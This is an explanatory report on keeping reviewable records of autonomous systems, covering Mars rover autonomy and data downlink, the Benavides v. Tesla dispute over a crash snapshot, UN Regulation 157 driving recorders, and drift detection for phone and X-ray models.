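Curiosity can choose its own rock targets with software called AEGIS. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes how the software finds geological features in images from the rover's cameras, ranks them and points the ChemCam instrument at the top-ranked one. ChemCam then vaporises a speck of rock with a laser to measure its composition. JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* counted 54 uses in roughly the first year after May 2016, mostly while the ground team was out of contact. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that over 2.5 km of new terrain, the software picked the material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without intelligent targeting.

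Those figures are nearly a decade old, but AEGIS is still in regular use. In July 2026, NASA described an 11-metre drive after which AEGIS picked a target for ChemCam to measure the next sol. Schwenzer (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852–4858*, describes a less routine case from that spring. The rover's data did not arrive in time for a Monday planning session, so the team did not know exactly where the rover was and could not choose rocks for it. The team planned two AEGIS observations instead. Delegating more to the rover when its data was late was reasonable, because little is lost if the laser hits a dull rock.

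Perseverance does much of its own driving. As it moves, its AutoNav software maps the ground from stereo images and steers around hazards. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the autonomous share of its travels at about 90%, against 6.2% for Curiosity. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of over 90%, but in its breakdown of the 42.3 km driven by December 2025, the rover covered 75% of the distance in the mode in which it avoids hazards by itself and 23% in a mode in which it follows the path sent from Earth. The 75% figure is the better measure of how much driving a reviewer has to check for the rover's own choices of route.

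Since October 2023, Perseverance's onboard planner has also decided when to start activities, when to heat motors and instruments, and when to sleep. Previously, engineers on Earth fixed these times and added generous margins. Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols and had made or revised its schedule 10,688 times. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the uploaded plan what the rover was doing at a given time, and needs a record of what actually ran. Curiosity has less control over its schedule, but it can go to sleep early when it finishes its tasks, according to JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA’s Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025).

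In December 2025 Perseverance also drove routes that a vision-capable AI had planned without human route planners, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). These routes were easier to oversee than AutoNav's because the team had them before the rover moved and could have rejected them.

### From the rover to the review team

Carsten divides a rover's records into three classes. Event reports are short messages noting that something happened. Engineering readings track quantities such as temperatures. Data products are files, which can hold anything from an image to a detailed history of a motor's movement. The program that writes a data product gives it a priority, and the rover sends its files in order of priority.

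An orbiter collects the rover's data by radio during a pass overhead of about 15 minutes, then relays them to Earth. Edwards, of JPL, reports rates of up to 2.048 megabits a second between Curiosity and one orbiter, with software that adjusts the rate during the pass to suit the signal. A pass could carry about 230 megabytes if it ran at the top rate throughout, but real passes carry far less. Curiosity's designers required 250 megabits per sol, or about 31 megabytes, and the link later delivered about twice that. At the doubled rate, sending the invented clinic's 560 X-ray images from one fortnight would take about 90 sols, even at 10 megabytes each.

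The most important limit is even tighter, because the data the team needs to plan the next sol often have to fit into a single afternoon pass. Carsten calls these decisional data, and they include pictures of the ground where a drive ended. Malin Space Science Systems' *Getting Data from the Mars Exploration Rovers* describes how the earlier rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, sent records by different routes depending on urgency. Records needed for the next day's decisions went straight to Earth or through the Odyssey orbiter, while another orbiter took 40 to 50 megabits of less urgent material per pass.

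Once the data arrive, review is quick. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Perseverance team takes under six hours on average to prepare a single-sol plan. A correction can then go up with the next set of instructions, whereas the clinic would have waited a fortnight for the chance to make one.

The rover can't keep everything until then. Perseverance's vision computer holds roughly the last 540 images it used for driving, and new ones overwrite the oldest. Engineers can request the images behind a particular manoeuvre, but the software numbers them backwards from the newest, so each number refers to a different image once the rover moves again. Engineers therefore have to retrieve the images they want before the next drive. The rate is about four stereo pairs a minute, so retrieving all of them would take over an hour. Carsten suggests adding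 permanent numbers. AutoNav bases its decisions on these images. Without them, a reviewer can still see where the rover went but can't check whether it interpreted the terrain correctly.

Operators also delete records on purpose. Carsten recommends that software write a small summary, with minimum, maximum and average values, alongside each large file. If the summary looks normal, the team may delete the large file without downloading it. This is sensible for a rover but risky for an audit log, because the deletion destroys the evidence of any fault that doesn't show in the summary. An operator who adopts the practice should at least log each deletion and who approved it.

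### What to send first

When a motor fault occurs on Perseverance or Curiosity, the software gives the files covering that period a high priority so that they are sent before routine data. Otherwise, the team would receive the routine data first, then have to request the relevant files and wait another planning cycle for them. The motor controller also keeps about the last ten seconds of movement at 512 samples a second, far more detail than the rover normally saves, and writes it to a high-priority file only if something goes wrong.

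This works for faults the software can recognise. A wrong threshold on the clinic's X-ray reader would raise no alarm, and the affected readings would wait with the rest. An operator could reduce that risk by sending a small random sample of ordinary readings at high priority alongside the reported faults.

Giving some records priority can also cause others to be lost. Phoenix, a lander that worked on Mars in 2008, gave high priority to data about maintaining its own files, which was normally a small amount. One day there was so much of it that science data couldn't be saved to permanent storage, according to JPL's *NASA Mars Lander to Dig Team Probes Flash Memory*. When the lander powered down for the night, it lost the science data still on board, none of which was high-priority. A fixed allowance for each class of record would prevent one class from taking all the space.

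Splitting records into many small files also causes problems. On Perseverance, every data product carries about 111 bytes of description, and large numbers of tiny files took longer to package than the radio took to send them, which wasted part of the pass. Spirit and Opportunity could store only a couple of thousand data products each, whatever their size. The clinic's device should therefore bundle its 560 log entries into a few files.

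### Interrupted transfers, duplicates and gaps

If the clinic's link drops partway through an upload, a device that sends its log as one indivisible file has to start again. Mars missions avoid this by sending files in labelled pieces. O'Reilly's *Downlink, or, It's All Downhill from Here* explains that Phoenix sent its images in uniquely identified segments, so a lost packet did not ruin the whole picture. For Spirit and Opportunity, according to *Ground Processing of Data From the Mars Exploration Rovers*, the software on Earth could identify and use a partial file even if only one packet arrived. It could also generate commands that acknowledged complete files and requested the missing parts of others, or leave the decision about resending to a person.

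Acknowledgements can get lost as well. If none arrives, the device has no way to determine whether its records were lost or only the reply was. Deleting the records could destroy the only copy. Resending them may create duplicates, but these are much easier to deal with, so the device should keep each record until the final archive confirms receipt. Confirmation from a relay is less reliable, because the relay might fail before passing the record on.

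To remove duplicates, the server needs a permanent identifier for each record, such as the device's name, the log's name and the record number. Suppose the clinic's server receives records 1 to 300, but the last acknowledgement to reach the device covers only 1 to 280. At the next link the device resends 281 to 300, and the server discards the duplicates because their identifiers and fingerprints match. If two records have the same identifier but different contents, the server should keep both and alert the reviewer. A software bug or tampering could be the cause, and discarding either copy would destroy evidence.

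Sending urgent records first makes gaps in the numbering hard to interpret. If record 545 arrives before record 200, record 200 may still be queued, or the device may have deleted or lost it. A good solution is to begin every upload with a list of the record numbers and fingerprints on the device. The fingerprints for 560 records take up about 18 kilobytes, which even a poor link can carry. The reviewer then knows which records exist before most of them arrive, and can check each later record against the list.

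Some gaps in the logs begin on the device. During a movement, Perseverance keeps motor records in fast temporary memory. It writes them to permanent storage only when the movement ends, because slow storage could interfere with motor control. If the rover's main computer restarts with the power still on, the software looks for surviving records at fixed memory addresses and saves them. If the power goes off, the records are probably lost. RuntimeGuard-AI V2, in its synchronised modes, instead waits for records to be written to disk.

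### Correcting the clock

A device that has been offline for weeks may also record the wrong time. Hazelrig and colleagues list the correlation of Perseverance's clock with Earth time among the products that the mission's teams regularly deliver to one another. The basic method is to compare the device's clock with a trusted one at two contacts, then assume that it ran at a steady rate between them. If the device's clock read c₁ at true time t₁ and c₂ at true time t₂, a record stamped c was made at

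t = t₁ + (c − c₁) × (t₂ − t₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

For Mars, the engineers also have to subtract the signal's travel time from its arrival time. If the clinic's clock was right at one link and 14 minutes slow at the next, two weeks later, a record from the middle of that period needs a correction of about 7 minutes.

The formula fails if the clock did not run steadily. Heat and cold change its rate slightly, and a power cut can reset it to a date years in the past. The device should therefore number its restarts and log the time elapsed since the latest one. Record numbers are more reliable than times for putting events in order. The server should store the corrected time beside the original instead of replacing it, since a changed record would no longer match its fingerprint.

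### The Bundle Protocol

Engineers call the general approach delay-tolerant networking. Ordinary internet connections rely on quick replies and a continuous path between sender and receiver. In a delay-tolerant network, every machine along the route stores the data before forwarding it, and may hold it for days.

The standard format is the Bundle Protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published version 7 in 2022. The sender wraps its data in a bundle labelled with the source, the destination, a creation time, a sequence number and a lifetime. The source, time and sequence number identify the bundle, so a receiver can recognise duplicates. If a bundle is too big for one contact, a machine on the route can split it into fragments, each marked with its position in the original. A device without a reliable clock can set the creation time to zero and attach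 the bundle's age instead.

The protocol leaves several decisions to the operator. Machines may delete a bundle when its lifetime expires, so an audit log needs a lifetime longer than the longest expected outage. The sender can request reports of a bundle's reception, forwarding, delivery or deletion, but these are optional. An earlier version marked bundles by urgency, which version 7 dropped. The earlier version also let a relay take over responsibility for resending a bundle, a feature that version 7 moved to a separate specification. The clinic would still need its own rules for what to send first, and its own confirmation from the archive before the device deletes anything.

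### Settled before contact is lost

Because a correction might arrive too late, the rover teams decide in advance what the software may do. Perseverance's planner cannot change the times set aside for communication. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, explains that other software checks each request to sleep against those times, so the planner can't put the rover to sleep during a scheduled contact. The same rule would suit other AI systems, because a device that can postpone its uploads, even just to save power, can also postpone its own review.

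The planner also can't operate the hardware directly. It starts command sequences that people have prepared, and the layers of fault protection that guard against human mistakes apply to it too. Gaines counted five anomaly reports from the planner's first year that involved flaws in its software. In two of the five cases, an activity was lost.

Human planners can mark zones on the map that the rover must not enter when AutoNav is driving. When Perseverance landed, engineers allowed AutoNav to climb slopes of at most 16 degrees, based on how a test rover had performed in sand. For two months in 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks made AutoNav driving impossible. Maimone and colleagues describe how a team then ran simulations and changed the limits and the software. When the new version went into use in August 2025, the engineers had not finished testing it because they had taken motors out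 of their test rover for another purpose. They kept the untested driving features switched off on Mars until the tests were complete.

Testing could not cover everything the planner might do. Hazelrig and colleagues meant to simulate every way a day might unfold, but they simulated only the most likely one and relied on limits and fault protection for the rest. The team spent about two years on tests, including three short trials on Mars, before handing over routine control.

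If a serious fault occurs anyway, the rover enters safe mode: it stops its planned work, protects its power and temperature, and waits for instructions. Carsten warns that the radio link may be slower in this state, so the records needed for recovery should be small. Perseverance's team then goes back to plans with times fixed on Earth, which the planner is not free to rearrange. Chien mentions one other occasion when the team did this, during conjunction, when Mars passes behind the Sun and contact stops. Conjunction is the longest silence the operators can predict, and Curiosity came out of one in January 2026, according to *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4788-4797* (2026).

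### Clinics, battlefields and lost devices

Acknowledgements, record numbers and clock correction work the same way on other devices, such as a laptop in a clinic, but the people and circumstances of a rover mission are harder to reproduce.

The rover team knows when to expect the next contact, so a missed one is a warning. A clinic's connection might fail because of a storm, an unpaid bill or a broken device, and these look the same from a distance. The rovers also have expert operators. Maimone and colleagues describe a robotics team of up to 60 engineers for Perseverance, though more than half of its members left during the period they cover. A rural clinic may have nobody who has ever opened the log. A bad decision on Mars endangers a machine, while a bad X-ray reading can send a patient with tuberculosis home untreated. A parked rover can usually wait safely for instructions, but a vehicle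 in traffic or a military unit under fire may not be able to.

If a device is destroyed, stolen or captured before its next link, its operator loses the records it hasn't sent. NASA learned this from Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent in 1999. According to *Entry, Descent, and Landing Communications*, NASA then required all future missions to communicate during critical events such as landing. A drone could similarly transmit a few lines about its state and chosen action before it does anything risky. A military operator might refuse to allow this, because a transmission can reveal the drone's position.

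The clinic has an easier remedy. If a fire destroys its machine at a random time between fortnightly uploads, an average of 280 readings are lost. Staff could copy the log entries every evening to a phone that leaves the building, since a day's 40 entries take up only about 20 kilobytes at the size Agent Flight Recorder uses. A fire would then destroy at most one day's entries, although the images would still be lost.

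These losses also bias the records that do arrive. If a navigation fault sends some vehicles off a cliff, the logs that reach the server come mostly from vehicles without the fault, and the software looks safer than it is. The operator therefore needs a separate list of every device in service, and should treat any device that stops reporting as a possible failure of the AI system until someone finds out what happened to it.

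## Who holds the record after upload: a Tesla crash and the UN rule for automated driving

A Mars rover sends its records to the organisation that built and runs it and wants to know what went wrong, but a car may send its records to a company that is about to be sued. Even if the upload is fast and complete, nobody else is guaranteed to see the records. The data dispute in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, is a well-documented example because Tesla staff had to testify about what happened to the record.

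### The crash and the collision snapshot

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that the car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which spun into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and killed her. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

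The car recorded what its cameras had detected before the crash, in a file that Tesla calls a collision snapshot. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui used court records and testimony to trace what happened to the file. The car uploaded it automatically just after the crash. Tesla's headquarters automatically confirmed receipt, and moments later the car "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. Testimony described this as standard practice. On most computers, unlinking a file removes its directory entry but leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them.

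So the car kept its record until the archive confirmed receipt, as a rover does to avoid losing files when a connection drops. This precaution doesn't stop the archive's owner from deleting the uploaded copy afterward. An engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database too.

### How the plaintiffs recovered it

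About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre, where one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged a meeting. One ran the central screen, and the other, the Autopilot control unit, held the snapshot. A technician plugged the screen's computer into another Tesla, downloaded data to Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never powered on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the inspection.

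Powering on the unit could have destroyed the evidence. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that powering it on starts automatic processes, sometimes including software updates, on the same storage that held the snapshot. Any of these processes could have overwritten the unlinked file.

Benavides's family sued in April 2021, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the case by a car-complaints website. By 2024, after years of asking Tesla for the data, the plaintiffs' lawyers were preparing for trial without it. As a last attempt to get it, they recovered the two computers from the Highway Patrol and got help from a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data. Tesla proposed powering on the unit to see what it held. The hacker objected strongly, and the two sides eventually agreed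 on terms for him to examine the data.

That October, greentheonly opened a forensic copy of the unit's contents, an exact duplicate that can be searched without touching the original. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The plaintiffs had waited five and a half years for data that Tesla had received within moments of the crash.

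The hacker used the data to make an annotated video for the jury. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path through the parked truck. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, argued that the video showed McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued that it showed a car failing to warn its driver that the road was ending. The jury still had to decide who was to blame, but without the snapshot it would also have had to guess what the car had detected.

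### Tesla's account and the rulings

Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had been "clumsy" with the data but had done nothing improper. In his opening statement, he told jurors that Tesla would "never think about hiding" data that helped its case. He also told them that the company had believed it did not have the snapshot, then found that it did. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. That statement is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony about a probable deletion, unless the deletion was incomplete or Tesla had a second copy.

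Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla's initial failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it themselves.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. In a motion filed later that month, Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly because of the evidence about how it handled the data. It argued that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data, and that the court had found no cover-up. Thadani and Siddiqui report a narrower finding, that the evidence of intent was insufficient. According to the motion, Bloom ruled that the data issue was irrelevant to punitive damages, but only after the jury had heard the evidence. She then let the plaintiffs argue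 in closing that the evidence showed Tesla's "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects.

It is unclear how much the dispute affected the award. Two people who were not on the jury have linked the two. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press that the jury understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up, and a person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a significant effect.

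In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla planned to appeal and claimed that a pre-trial agreement capped punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or apply a three-to-one cap under Florida law, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026).

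### One copy, held by an interested party

Much of what happened to the snapshot made sense as engineering. Uploading a crash record immediately protects it from fire, theft and a dead battery. Deleting the local copy frees storage, and a company can't keep every file on its servers forever. But together these steps left the only readily usable copy with a company that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars because of that record.

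That company then decided where its staff searched for the record, how they described the result and how much outsiders learned about what the car normally records. Going by the judge's finding, a careless search is enough to explain, without any bad faith, why a bereaved family spent years without the evidence.

The data survived mostly by luck. The police had kept the hardware, nothing had overwritten the file, and the plaintiffs found someone who could read it. Greentheonly said he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today, because Tesla has since tightened access.

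Investigators who have the hardware still can't read its data if only the manufacturer can decode it. Fortune (2018) reported that after an earlier Tesla crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, said it needed Tesla's help to decode the recorded data.

Anchoring the snapshot's fingerprint would have helped the plaintiffs prove early on that the file existed, but not recover its contents.

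### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 instead requires a small recorder whose contents people can read from the car. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane and control its speed, up to 130 km/h, without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It did not exist at the time of the Key Largo crash, and it would not have covered Autopilot, which leaves the driver in charge. It is still a useful comparison because it sets out in law what a recorder must keep.

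The recorder is called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, or DSSAD. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), it must make an entry when:

- the driver activates the system, or it deactivates because the driver switches it off, steers, accelerates or brakes;
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason, such as a planned motorway exit, an unexpected hazard, an absent or unresponsive driver, or a fault;
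- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input;
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends, or the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, for example because the driver has not responded to a request to take over;
- the car detects a collision, or something triggers its event data recorder, a separate device that stores crash data;
- the system or the vehicle suffers a severe failure;
- the system abandons a lane change.

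The recorder has to keep the start and end of ordinary lane changes and intentional line crossings only if they come in the 30 seconds before certain serious events, such as a collision. It must also keep the start of a lane change if it comes in the five seconds before the driver overrides the system.

Each entry needs a date, a time to the second and a time zone. The time must be accurate to within one second. If several entries share a timestamp, their order must still be clear. A reader must also be able to identify the software version present at the time.

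The regulation sets no binding minimum for storage. For now, the manufacturer only has to document the recorder's capacity. According to a footnote, the UN working party on automated vehicles is considering a capacity of 2,500 timestamps, meant to cover six months of use at about 14 a day. When the recorder is full, it may overwrite data, but only starting with the oldest entries and in line with any legal requirements to keep data available.

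The regulation requires "adequate" protection against manipulation such as erasure. It suggests an anti-tampering design but does not prescribe one, so a manufacturer could use a hash chain, secure hardware or something else that satisfies the authority approving the car.

The entries must survive a crash as severe as those in the UN's impact tests and remain retrievable even without the main power supply. They must be easy to read through at least the standard diagnostic port, the socket that mechanics use, and the manufacturer must provide instructions. The regulation leaves the question of who may read them to national and regional law. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the international carmakers' association OICA complained to the working party about the lack of harmonised rules on availability, access and retrieval, and reported that some countries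 wanted extra data, such as location.

The recorder rules have changed little since then. A supplement clarified the entry for abandoned lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2023), and the amendments due for a vote in March 2027 concern other matters (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026).

### The two records compared

| | Tesla's collision snapshot in 2019 | Recorder under UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
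| Completeness | What the cameras detected before the crash | Changes of control, manoeuvres, failures and collisions |
| Independent access | Through Tesla, or a specialist with the hardware | Through a standard port, if national law allows |
| Retention | Car marked its copy for deletion after upload; Tesla controlled the other | Stays available until newer entries overwrite it; no binding minimum |
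| Privacy | Images of bystanders on a company's servers | No requirement to store images or location |

Regulation 157 provides better access because an investigator who has the car and the legal right to read its record can do so without hiring a hacker. Its retention rule is weaker than it looks, though, because a recorder with room for 2,500 entries would fill up in about six months at 14 entries a day but in only 50 days at 50 a day. Benavides's family sued almost two years after the crash. A wrecked car in police storage makes no new entries, but a car that returns to the road after a minor collision could overwrite the evidence long before anyone files a claim.

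The short list of entries helps protect privacy, although dates and times can still reveal a person's movements. If national law requires it, someone who reads the entries together with the event data recorder gets only the time between each entry and the crash trigger, without the date or anything that identifies the vehicle or its user. A 2026 proposal for event data recorders also leaves out the date, time and location and the identity of the vehicle and its users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026). An investigator can still reconstruct the sequence of a crash from relative times, but needs the date and time from another source to match it with a traffic camera or a phone record.

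### What a list of mode changes cannot explain

If a car with only a Regulation 157 recorder had crashed in the same way as McGee's, the entries might show that the system was active, the driver pressed the accelerator, and the car detected a collision. Tesla said in its motion that McGee's car had warned him it would not brake because his foot was on the accelerator, so an entry about the pedal would matter a great deal in deciding who was in control. If there was no entry for an emergency manoeuvre, an investigator would also know that the system had not started one.

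The entries would not show why. The cameras might have missed the Tahoe. The software might have detected it but treated it as outside the car's lane, or recognised the danger and still planned a path through it. Or the software might have planned correctly, but the accelerator prevented the braking. All four faults could leave the same few entries, yet an engineer would fix each one differently, and a jury might blame different people for them.

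The timestamps are also too coarse for questions like these. McGee's car crashed roughly 1.9 seconds after its first reported detection of a vehicle. Two timestamps that are each off by up to a second can misstate the gap between them by up to two seconds, so an extra entry for "obstacle detected" would not establish how long the car or driver had to react.

The recorder's purpose helps explain the short list. The UN working party agreed in 2022 that the recorder was mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, with liability as a possible secondary use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes a UN effort to define data for investigating incidents as well as monitoring safety.

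That effort has fed into a broader regulation on automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reported that the regulation requires a recorder that makes safety-relevant data available for oversight. It is not yet in force. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July 2026, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes a recorder that keeps timestamped events, as well as continuous data on the car's motion and its sensors around triggering events such as collisions. Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would require images from seven seconds before such a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

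At 62 mph, a car travels about 640 feet in seven seconds, so those images would have covered both detections in the Key Largo video. They would show what was in front of the car, but not how the software interpreted it. To determine that, an investigator also needs the software's detections and planned path, or the exact software version and enough of its inputs to run it again.

In January 2026, Sweden asked whether the UN would align Regulation 157's recorder with the newer rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. That change would be a clear improvement for perception errors.

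### The case against storing everything

If a short list explains too little, a manufacturer could record everything, but the video would soon fill the car's storage and be expensive to upload over a mobile network, and almost nobody would watch it. Suppose a car has eight cameras that each produce one megabyte of compressed video a second. An hour of driving would take up 28.8 gigabytes, while the 14 seconds around a crash would take up 112 megabytes.

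Privacy is the stronger objection. A complete archive would show where the driver lives, who rides in the car and everyone it passes, including pedestrians who have not agreed to be recorded. Employees could misuse it, outsiders could steal it, and the police could demand it for reasons unrelated to the car's safety.

Saving detailed data only around a trigger avoids most of these problems, but it misses errors that trigger nothing. A car that passes a cyclist too closely may save no images if it doesn't hit the cyclist. As with the clinic's readings, a small random sample of ordinary records would help, but it would rarely include the incident disputed in a lawsuit.

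### Custody after the upload

A better recorder would not settle who holds the data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that recorder data must be readily available through a publicly standardised interface, whether stored on or off the vehicle. That would help a family like Benavides's only if the record still existed when they asked for it.

The smallest change would be to have the car keep its copy until an independent party, such as a regulator's archive, confirmed that it had received the full record and that the fingerprint matched. A receipt from the manufacturer would no longer be enough. Waiting for this confirmation would take more local storage. If the invented clinic had to wait an extra fortnight for it, its machine would hold up to 1,120 images instead of 560, which would easily fit on a computer with room for at least 30,000. A car full of video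 has less room to spare, so it should reserve space for crash records and delete ordinary footage first.

This rule protects the record only until the receipt arrives. After that, protection depends on the independent archive keeping its copy.

With two repositories, the device sends the same record to the manufacturer and to a body the manufacturer does not control. Deleting one copy then doesn't destroy the evidence, and an investigator can compare the two copies to detect a change. The second body must also be able to read the format without the manufacturer's help, which the crash investigators in 2018 could not do. The main drawback is that a second organisation holds sensitive images, and a breach at either one exposes them.

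A sealed copy reduces that risk. The device encrypts the record before sending it, so the custodian can't read the data or watch the crash video it stores. The key can be split among, say, the car's owner, the manufacturer and a court, so that any two of them can open the record and the manufacturer can't block access alone. But the manufacturer writes the encryption software, and a custodian who can't look inside the file won't notice if it is empty or lacks what the driving software detected. A regulator should therefore stage test crashes, open the sealed records and check them against what happened.

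For crash video, a sealed copy outside the manufacturer's control is probably the best of these options, because the video is sensitive and few people ever need to see it. The records of mode changes that Regulation 157 requires are small and less revealing, so keeping them in the car and in a second repository would be enough.

Every custodian also needs a rule for when to suspend deletion. A fixed minimum retention period, like those in the EU's AI Act, covers routine records, but a lawsuit can begin after it ends. A detected collision should suspend deletion in the car and at every repository until someone independent of the manufacturer lifts the hold. Investigators who recover the hardware should copy its storage before anyone powers it on, and record the copy's fingerprint. At the service centre in 2019, only the people representing Tesla knew how the Autopilot unit worked.

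## Checking delayed records for drift: experiments with phones and X-ray readers

Once an authorized reviewer has the complete log, they have to judge whether the device still works as it did when the operator approved it. At the invented clinic, this means comparing 560 X-ray readings with the approved baseline. The reviewer needs checks that use the whole batch, because a single score of 0.6 looks normal whether or not the software has drifted.

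### Hashes, statistics and accuracy

The least demanding check uses hashes. When the operator approves a model, it keeps a hash of the model file and another of the settings file. The device recomputes both whenever it loads the model and writes them to the log, which takes 64 bytes with SHA-256. If either hash differs from the approved one, someone has replaced or edited a file. A deployed model is static, as the court in the Anthropic case found, so if both hashes match, the reviewer can largely rule out the model and its settings as the cause of any drift, though the X-ray machine and the patients may still have changed.

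A statistical check compares the logged inputs and outputs with a reference sample, such as the readings from the approval trial. The inputs might be the brightness of the images or the ages of the patients, and the outputs might be the median score or the share of readings flagged as abnormal. The check doesn't require knowing which patients had tuberculosis, but a change in these figures doesn't establish that the device has become less accurate. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), a study of chest X-ray monitoring, separates changes that a monitor can detect from those that affect the task and those that do harm.

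An accuracy check compares the outputs with correct answers. For the clinic, these can come from sputum tests, whose results arrive days later and only for some patients, or from a fixed test set of old X-rays with known answers, which the device rereads at intervals. The same software should give the same image the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences, so rereading even 20 stored images would reveal most version changes. Because the images are old, rereading them can't reveal anything about new patients or a failing X-ray machine.

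| What changed at the clinic | Hashes differ? | Statistics shift? | Fixed test set shifts? | Sputum results shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New software version | Yes | Usually | Yes | Perhaps, after a delay |
| Fault in the X-ray machine | No | Often | No | Perhaps, after a delay |
| More elderly patients | No | Yes | No | Perhaps, without any fault |
| Tuberculosis that looks different on X-rays | No | Perhaps not | No | Yes, with enough tests |

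An operator needs all of these checks. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) used X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that tracking accuracy alone was a poor way to detect changes in the input data. It also found that detection depended heavily on the number of images, which is a problem for a clinic that makes only 40 readings a day.

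### Nazar: finding drift on phones

*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that detects drift on many phones and then adapts the models, without anyone checking whether the models' answers are correct. Its image models are now old, but the design is still useful to study because it covers every step from detecting drift on the phone to adapting the model.

Nazar checks for drift on the phone. An image classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and Nazar marks a prediction as possible drift if the highest probability is below 0.9. This takes almost no extra computing because the model already calculates the probabilities. Hao and colleagues considered eight published methods and rejected six that needed an extra data set, a second model or heavier computation. The other remaining method compared a batch of predictions with the training data. It did slightly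 better with batches of more than four images, but using it would have required deciding how long a phone should wait to fill a batch.

Individual flags are not very reliable. The usual measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the distorted images the detector flags, FP the clean images it flags, and FN the distorted images it misses. The detector's best score was 0.73 on a set with equal numbers of clean and distorted images. Flagging every image in that set would score 0.67, so a single flag is weak evidence that an image is distorted.

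Nazar therefore looks for patterns across many phones. For each prediction, the phone sends the cloud a log entry with the time, the phone's identifier and location, the model version and whether the prediction was flagged. The cloud can add the weather by looking up the time and place. By default, the phone also uploads 1% of its images.

To find causes, the Nazar software searches for details that often occur together with flags. Hao and colleagues illustrate this with five log entries from phones in New York and Helsinki. Both entries made in snow are flagged, and so is one of the three made in clear weather, so a flag is three times as likely in snow. Nazar ranks possible causes by this risk ratio. By default, a cause must have a ratio of at least 1.1 and appear in at least 1% of all entries and at least 1% of flagged entries, and at least 51% of the entries it appears in must be flagged.

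New York also passes these tests, because two of its three entries are flagged. Nazar then clears the flags that snow already explains and tests New York again. Only one of the three entries is still flagged, which is below the 51% minimum, so New York drops out. Nazar also merges narrower causes, such as snow in New York, into broader ones, which leaves snow as the only cause.

The cloud then adjusts a copy of the model until it gives more confident answers on the uploaded images that share this cause. It changes only some small layers, which take up 0.4 MB of a 92 MB model, so a phone can store several versions and use the one that best matches its current conditions. An update this small would also suit a device with a poor connection.

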